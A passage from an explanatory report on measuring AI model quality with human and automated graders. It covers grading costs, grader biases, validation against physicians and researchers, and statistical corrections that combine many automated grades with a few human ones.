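The accuracy of a ranking also depends on how evaluators allocate their ratings. Freitag and colleagues simulated different ways of allocating 900 ratings and got more accurate rankings by rating three consecutive sentences from each of many documents than by rating longer passages from fewer documents. They estimated that a reliable ranking would need about 950 ratings per system for English-to-German translation and 3,720 for Chinese-to-English, so a number that is enough for one kind of work may be far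 too small for another.

Training graders seems worthwhile, but it has limits. Mei and colleagues trained their coders for three weeks and reached 73% agreement. In *Towards Scalable Measurement of Durable Skills* (2026), experts scored conversations for skill in conflict resolution and project management, and kappa was between 0.45 and 0.64 even after several rounds of calibration. Neither study compared trained graders with untrained ones, so it isn't clear how much the training helped. Clark and colleagues did, and found that a few minutes of training had only a small effect.

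Belz and colleagues' strongest recommendation is better reporting, since nobody can repeat an evaluation without knowing what its graders did. In 2022 the main conferences in language research introduced a checklist that asks authors about their human graders, but Kunilovskaya and colleagues found no clear jump in reporting after that. Reporting was already improving before the checklist, and it improved more slowly afterwards.

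Planting errors is the most direct way to test whether graders notice mistakes. Even 50 planted errors give a rough estimate. If graders catch 35 of them, their detection rate is 70%, give or take about 13 percentage points. The errors have to resemble the ones the model makes, so it is better to take them from the model's own earlier drafts. Graders who catch every easy-to-spot error, such as a misspelled drug name, may still overlook a fluent sentence that gives a plausible reason for the wrong treatment.

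## What human grading costs and how far automated graders can replace it

GDPval's expert graders spent more than an hour on each comparison, so the 1,980 comparisons for each model took about a year of full-time work. Few organisations can pay for that whenever a developer releases a new model, and many now use another language model as the grader. People still have to write the rubric, set a baseline and find out how often the automated grader is wrong.

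### Hours, rubrics and baselines

*PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe et al., 2025) tested whether AI agents could replicate 20 machine-learning papers. An agent received a paper and had to write code that reproduced its experiments, without looking at the original code. Each paper's rubric divides its main results into requirements small enough that an expert who knows the paper could check each one in under 15 minutes. The agent's score is the weighted share of requirements it meets. The 20 rubrics contain 8,316 requirements, or about 416 per paper.

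An expert needed tens of hours to grade one attempt. The main experiment produced 360 attempts (six models, 20 papers, three tries each), so at 20 hours per attempt and $50 an hour, human grading would have cost $360,000. The automated grader cost about $66 per attempt, or $24,000 in total.

That saving doesn't account for the work of writing the rubrics. An expert needed several full days to write each one, and several weeks passed between the first reading of the paper and final approval. One of the paper's original authors helped with each rubric, and the team struggled to train other people to write rubrics well enough.

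The human baseline also took a lot of skilled work. Eight people who had or were studying for a PhD in machine learning made three attempts at each of four papers, working part-time for up to four weeks. On three of the papers, the best attempts averaged 41.4% after 48 hours of work, while OpenAI's o1 reached 26.6%. The baseline shows that o1's score is less poor than it might look, because qualified people also lost more than half the points.

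For HealthBench, which Arora, Wei and colleagues at OpenAI published in 2025, 262 physicians wrote 48,562 criteria for judging answers in 5,000 conversations about health. A criterion might, for example, award points for telling someone with crushing chest pain to call an ambulance. The model GPT-4.1 then checks each answer against the criteria. The criteria can be reused for every new model, whereas physicians' grades for one model's answers would be little help in evaluating the next. But fixed criteria can miss faults that appear only in newer models, so someone should occasionally read the answers without using them.

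### Longer tasks and late results

METR measures time horizons by paying people to do the tasks it gives to models. According to *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026), METR pays at least $50 an hour, so a 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000 per person. Hiring two people for each of 50 such tasks would cost at least $800,000. METR might also struggle to find enough people, since many experienced programmers would have to quit their jobs to take part.

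On a fixed budget, longer tasks mean fewer tasks and less precise results. METR estimated in early 2026 that Claude Opus 4.6 had a time horizon of about 12 hours, with an interval from 5 to 66 hours. The model could already do some of the hardest tasks in the collection, so there was little evidence of where its limit was. METR's Joel Becker told Lee that adding or removing one task could have moved the estimate to 8 or 20 hours.

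Long tasks, such as month-long projects, are also harder to grade because the grader has more to read and is less certain what counts as success. Lee points out that in real workplaces, goals can change during a project, and people may disagree at the end about whether it went well.

Results can be out of date by the time they are published. The Oxford trial of medical advice was published 16 months after its last participant finished. If time horizons double every six or seven months, as Lee says, they would have doubled more than twice in that period.

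Adding newer models to an old study isn't simple either. *EuroExec* (2026), a benchmark of executive decisions that experts grade, warns that an organisation gradually loses access to its original graders, and that a new panel would give different scores. An evaluator could have each new panel regrade some of the old answers. If a new panel scores them five points lower on average, it is probably stricter, and the evaluator can allow for that when comparing new models with old ones.

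### How an automated grader works

An automated grader is usually an ordinary language model prompted with the original request, the work to grade and the grading instructions. The model typically writes out its reasons and ends with a verdict that a program can read. It can grade one piece of work or choose between two.

A grader given only the request and the answer has to work out what a correct answer would be. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) tested GPT-4 as a grader on 20 comparisons of answers to mathematics questions. It accepted an incorrect answer 14 times, but only 3 times when the prompt also included a reference solution. Similarly, a grader of discharge letters needs the patient's record to detect omissions.

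A rubric replaces one broad question with many narrow ones. PaperBench's grader considers one requirement at a time, using the paper, the whole rubric and part of the agent's submission. Submissions are often too long for the model to read in full, so it ranks the files by relevance and reads the top ten. This keeps the cost down, but the grader will miss faults in the other files.

The choice of model makes a large difference. Starace and colleagues compared several graders with people's verdicts on attempts to replicate five papers.

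| Grader | F1 score | Cost per paper |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 0.49 | $0 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.59 | $8 |
| GPT-4o | 0.73 | $120 |
| o3-mini | 0.83 | $66 |
| o1 | 0.84 | $830 |

They chose o3-mini, which was nearly as accurate as o1 for less than a tenth of the price. They still consider it less accurate than an expert. It misjudged 17% of the individual requirements, or roughly 70 per paper. The final score can still be close to the truth if wrong passes and wrong fails balance out, but it will be too high if most mistakes are wrong passes.

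### Checking the grader against people

Suppose a hospital network has 5,000 AI-drafted discharge letters. An automated grader passes 82% of them. Family doctors also grade a random sample of 300 without seeing the automated grades.

| | Doctors pass | Doctors fail | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grader passes | 204 | 39 | 243 |
| Grader fails | 6 | 51 | 57 |
| Total | 210 | 90 | 300 |

The grader agrees with the doctors on 255 letters, or 85%, but it passes 39 of the 90 letters the doctors fail. Agreement is high despite these errors because most of the letters are good. To avoid this problem, *Balanced Accuracy* (2025) recommends averaging the share of good work that a grader passes and the share of bad work that it fails. Here these shares are 97% and 57%, so balanced accuracy is 77%. Like human graders' errors, the automated grader's errors shrink the measured differences between models.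 They multiply the true gap by 0.97 + 0.57 − 1 = 0.54, so a gap of 20 percentage points would appear as about 11.

Zheng and colleagues popularized automated grading with a study in which people and GPT-4 judged which of two chatbot answers was better. Leaving out ties, GPT-4 agreed with people 85% of the time, while people agreed with one another 81% of the time. A grader can agree with people more than they agree with one another if people make occasional careless mistakes. Two people may disagree because either of them slipped, but a grader that always gave the verdict most people would give would disagree with a person only when that person slipped. Matching human agreement on ordinary chatbot questions was a real achievement, though it doesn't show how well the grader will do on medical letters.

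Results in specialist work have been more mixed. Arora and colleagues tested GPT-4.1 as a grader on HealthBench criteria that several physicians had also graded. In five of seven areas, it agreed with the physicians more than the average physician did. However, the test covered 34 criteria that several physicians had agreed were important. Most of the other criteria were each written by a single physician, and nobody ran the same check on them. GDPval's grader agreed with experts at a rate within five percentage points of the rate at which experts agreed with one another. But the AI graders for the Remote Labor Index overrated newer models by a factor of two or three.

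Researchers don't always do these checks. *Validating LLMs in social science* (Desai, Card and Jacobs, 2026) found 50 measurements made with language models, such as whether a post is offensive, in 27 papers from eight leading journals. Researchers reported no validation for eight of the measurements. They defined 29 with no more than a word or short phrase, leaving the meaning of "offensive", for example, up to the model. Some human-labelled samples were also tiny, such as 50 out of 68,000 posts. If 1% of posts threatened violence, about 60% of random samples of 50 would contain no threats, so those samples couldn't show whether the model recognises them.

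### Biases in current graders

Zheng and colleagues also described three biases in automated graders that evaluators still worry about. When they swapped the order of two answers, GPT-4 gave the same verdict only about 65% of the time. When they padded an answer with a reworded copy of its own list, two weaker models rated the padded version higher about 91% of the time, and GPT-4 did so about 9% of the time. GPT-4 also seemed to favour its own answers, though there was too little data to be sure.

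The order in which options are presented still affects the judgments of 2026 models. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) had models choose between pairs of research proposals and found that swapping the order changed a model's stated probability by up to 25 percentage points. Evaluators can ask in both orders and average the answers, which doubles the cost. Averaging removes the advantage of coming first, but it can't create a preference where the model has none. The models most affected by order also tended to be less accurate after averaging.

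Length bias is harder to correct. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) lists a preference for longer answers among the known biases and shows that comparisons alone can't separate it from real quality. If a grader keeps choosing the longer of two discharge letters, the longer letters may be more complete, or the grader may just favor length. In the first case, subtracting points for length would wrongly lower the scores of the better letters. A few trusted human verdicts can help distinguish the two cases. The evaluator can also give the grader the same content presented in two ways, so that any difference in the verdicts comes from the presentation.

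Evaluators can also bias a grader by accident through the graded examples they often add to the prompt to show what they want. *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt* (2026) kept the answers the same and changed only how many of the examples were passes. Mostly passing examples raised the measured accuracy by 26.8 points on NExT-QA, a benchmark of questions about videos, and by 15.6 points on a similar benchmark. Mostly failing examples had no comparable effect, so this mistake only makes models look better. The paper advises using equal numbers of passes and fails and averaging over at least four sets of examples. It also advises checking the grader against people for each new kind of material, since balanced examples don't make individual verdicts reliable.

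A few well-chosen examples graded by people can improve an automated grader. *Can Programs Replace LLM Judges?* (2026) studied graders of search results, including short programs written by a language model. Sixteen human grades per topic raised the programs' agreement with people by about 0.10 to 0.17 on Krippendorff's alpha and removed most of their tendency to grade too high. More than half the improvement came from the first four examples, one for each possible grade. Examples probably help because they show where one grade ends and the next begins, which written guidelines leave open.

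The evidence on whether current models favour their own work is less firm. A model may score its own answers higher because they are better, so a test needs human verdicts on the same answers. GDPval's grader may have favoured other OpenAI models, but the evidence for that has other possible explanations. Using a grader from a different developer is a sensible precaution, though it helps less if both models learned the same mistakes from similar training data.

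### Judging research proposals

Baig and colleagues built TASTE to find out whether models can judge work that has no answer key. It contains 92 pairs of AI safety research proposals, all written by Claude Opus 4.6. Researchers with six months to four years of experience decided which proposal in each pair was better.

Making 92 usable pairs of proposals took about 90 hours of researchers' time. For every five prompts, which came with 15 proposals, a researcher spent 90 minutes grading alone and an hour discussing disagreements with a colleague. Four researchers did this for each of the 45 prompts. The team then kept only pairs where a researcher felt strongly confident and had scored the two proposals at least two points apart on a five-point scale.

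The best model, Claude Fable 5, matched the researchers' choices 60% of the time. The team estimated that another researcher would match them 77% of the time. With only 92 pairs, each model's score is uncertain by about 10 points either way, so 60% is barely distinguishable from guessing and the ranking of the models is unreliable. The 77% estimate is also uncertain. A more common measure of agreement gives 83%, but it covers only 50 of the pairs.

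Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were among the leading models on general agentic benchmarks but scored near chance on TASTE. Evaluators therefore can't assume that a model with high scores on those benchmarks will grade well.

Some of Fable 5's errors had an identifiable cause. Baig and colleagues found that models put too much weight on how well a proposal answered its prompt, even though the instructions told them not to. Fable 5 was right on 69% of the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different prompts. Its overall average of 60% implies that it was right on only about a quarter of the other 18 pairs, where both proposals answered the same prompt and guessing would get about half right. When the team removed the prompt, models improved by 17 points on these same-prompt pairs. That is only about three pairs, but it suggests that better instructions could close part of the gap.

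A commenter on the LessWrong post about *TASTE* made the fair objection that neither the people nor the models had enough resources to form a considered opinion. Researchers had about six minutes to read and score each proposal before the discussion. *TASTE* therefore measures how well models predict researchers' fairly quick preferences, and a proposal that looks dull after six minutes may still lead to a good paper.

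### When the experts disagree

Before discussion and filtering, researchers in the TASTE study agreed with one another only 53% of the time, barely above chance. The 77% figure therefore applies to unusually clear cases. On an ordinary pair of proposals, a model that agreed with a researcher 53% of the time would do as well as a colleague, but neither would be much help in judging the pair.

The team recorded the discussions to find out why people had disagreed. In 17% of cases somebody had misread the proposal, and in 9% somebody didn't know about earlier work. Discussion can correct these mistakes. But 23% of the disagreements came from different expectations, such as whether a technique would work on other models, and 21% from different views of how much importance, novelty and practicality should count. No automated grader could match both sides of such a disagreement.

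An evaluator could treat the graders' majority vote as the right answer. This is reasonable if the minority made a mistake. If the graders have different standards, however, two grades are defensible, and the evaluator would count the automated grader as wrong for choosing the less popular one. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (2025) deals with this problem by having people mark every grade they consider reasonable. The evaluator could also validate the automated grader separately against each standard. For example, a hospital that requires a reason for every change of medicine should check the automated grader against doctors who require one too, because good agreement with more lenient doctors would be very little evidence that it applies the hospital's standard.

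### Combining many automated grades with a few human ones

The network of hospitals has 5,000 automated grades that are too generous and 300 human grades that it trusts. It can use the human grades to correct the automated ones. On the shared 300 letters, doctors passed 70% and the grader passed 81%, so the grader was 11 points too generous. The corrected estimate is

82% + (70% − 81%) = 71%.

This is also more precise than using the 300 human grades alone. The uncertainty now comes mostly from the letters on which the grader and the doctors disagree. Score each of the 300 letters +1 if only the doctors passed it, −1 if only the grader did, and 0 if they agreed. These scores average −0.11, and 15% of them aren't zero, so their variance is 0.15 − 0.11², or about 0.138. The standard error of the corrected estimate is

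√(0.138 / 300 + 0.82 × 0.18 / 5,000) ≈ 2.2 percentage points.

With only the 300 human grades, the standard error would be √(0.7 × 0.3 / 300), or about 2.6 points. To get it down to 2.2 points without the automated grader, doctors would have to grade about 429 letters, 43% more. The automated grades are therefore worth buying if together they cost less than the 129 additional human grades.

The network can do slightly better by giving the grader less influence. In this example the best weight is about 0.7:

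70% + 0.7 × (82% − 81%) = 70.7%.

The standard error falls to 2.1 points, as if doctors had graded almost 60% more letters. If the grader's verdicts were uncorrelated with the doctors', the best weight would be zero and the network would use only the human grades.

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) describes a different correction, which uses the shares of good letters passed and bad letters failed. With the figures in the table, it gives

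(0.82 + 0.567 − 1) / (0.971 + 0.567 − 1) ≈ 72%.

This correction's standard error is about 3.3 points, worse than using the human grades alone, because dividing by 0.54 also magnifies the errors. The paper finds that the correction beats human grades only in some circumstances, especially with accurate automated graders and pass rates near 50%. Unlike simple subtraction, it still works when the human-graded letters aren't a random sample, such as when doctors deliberately grade extra bad letters, as long as the grader's two error rates are the same in both sets.

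Those rates may differ. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) notes that a grader can be reliable on one part of the material and poor on another, and allows for separate error rates. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that comparing models is riskier than grading one, because the grader may make different errors about each. If a second model writes more smoothly and the grader overrates it by 20 points, subtracting the 11 points measured for the first model leaves the second model's score 9 points too high. The safest remedy is for doctors to grade a sample of each model's output.

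### A limit on the savings

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025) proved that such corrections can cut the number of human grades needed by at most half when verdicts are simply right or wrong and the automated grader is no more accurate than the model it grades. They also found that the savings in practice were smaller than this limit allows.

For example, suppose a model answers 90% of questions correctly and an automated grader's verdicts are also right 90% of the time. In 1,000 answers, the model and the grader each make 100 mistakes. At best, the grader fails all 100 bad answers and wrongly fails 100 good ones, so half of the answers it fails are good. Even with the best weighting and unlimited automated grades, 100 human grades would then be only as useful as about 180 without the grader. If the grader instead misses 50 bad answers and fails 50 good ones, 100 human grades would be as useful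 as about 125.

This limit matters most for the newest models, which may be better than any available grader. As a model improves, its mistakes become rarer, so a grader has to become more accurate to remain equally useful. The limit doesn't apply when the grader is more accurate than the model, for instance because it has the answer key. It also doesn't apply to the network's grader, which agrees with doctors on 85% of letters, while only about 71% of the letters are usable. Even so, the saving there is below half.

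Savings can be much larger on objective criteria. If the grader and the doctors disagreed on only 2% of letters, in equal numbers each way, the 300 human grades would be worth about 2,200. That level of agreement is plausible when the question is whether a letter names somebody responsible for follow-up, but much less plausible when it is whether a doctor could use the letter without phoning the hospital.

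### Dividing the work

People who favour automated grading have good arguments. Automated grading costs little, applies the same prompt to every letter and isn't affected by fatigue. It can also find things people miss, as the AI agents did when they helped OpenAI audit SWE-Bench Pro. Human graders are imperfect too, and someone with three minutes to check a long document may well do worse than a current model that reads all of it.

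Critics reply that people must validate the grader again for each new use. The effect of unbalanced examples, the failures on TASTE and the experience with the Remote Labor Index all support this objection. Automated grading can still be useful because validation can be fairly cheap. A few hundred human grades are enough to expose a grader that scores 11 points too high.

Errors that the grader shares with the model it grades are harder to fix. If the model that writes a letter misses an interaction between two drugs, a grader based on a similar model may miss it too. The doctors' grades will show the error only if the doctors notice the interaction themselves, so the network should have pharmacists check the medicines for high-risk patients.

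Some checks have a clear answer, such as whether every medicine in the record appears in the letter. An ordinary program is best for these if the records are tidy, and an automated grader is a good choice if they aren't. People should judge whether a letter is useful, at least until the grader's judgments have matched theirs. Current evidence gives little reason to rely on a model to choose between research proposals.

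Automated graders are especially useful for finding rare errors. Suppose 5 of 500 letters are dangerous, and a grader flags 50 letters, including 4 of those 5. A doctor who reads the 50 flagged letters can stop four dangerous ones, but would have to read about 100 randomly chosen letters to find one. However, the doctor can't tell from the flagged letters how many dangerous ones the grader missed. To estimate that, the doctor also has to read random samples of the unflagged letters over many weeks, because only about one in 450 of them is dangerous.
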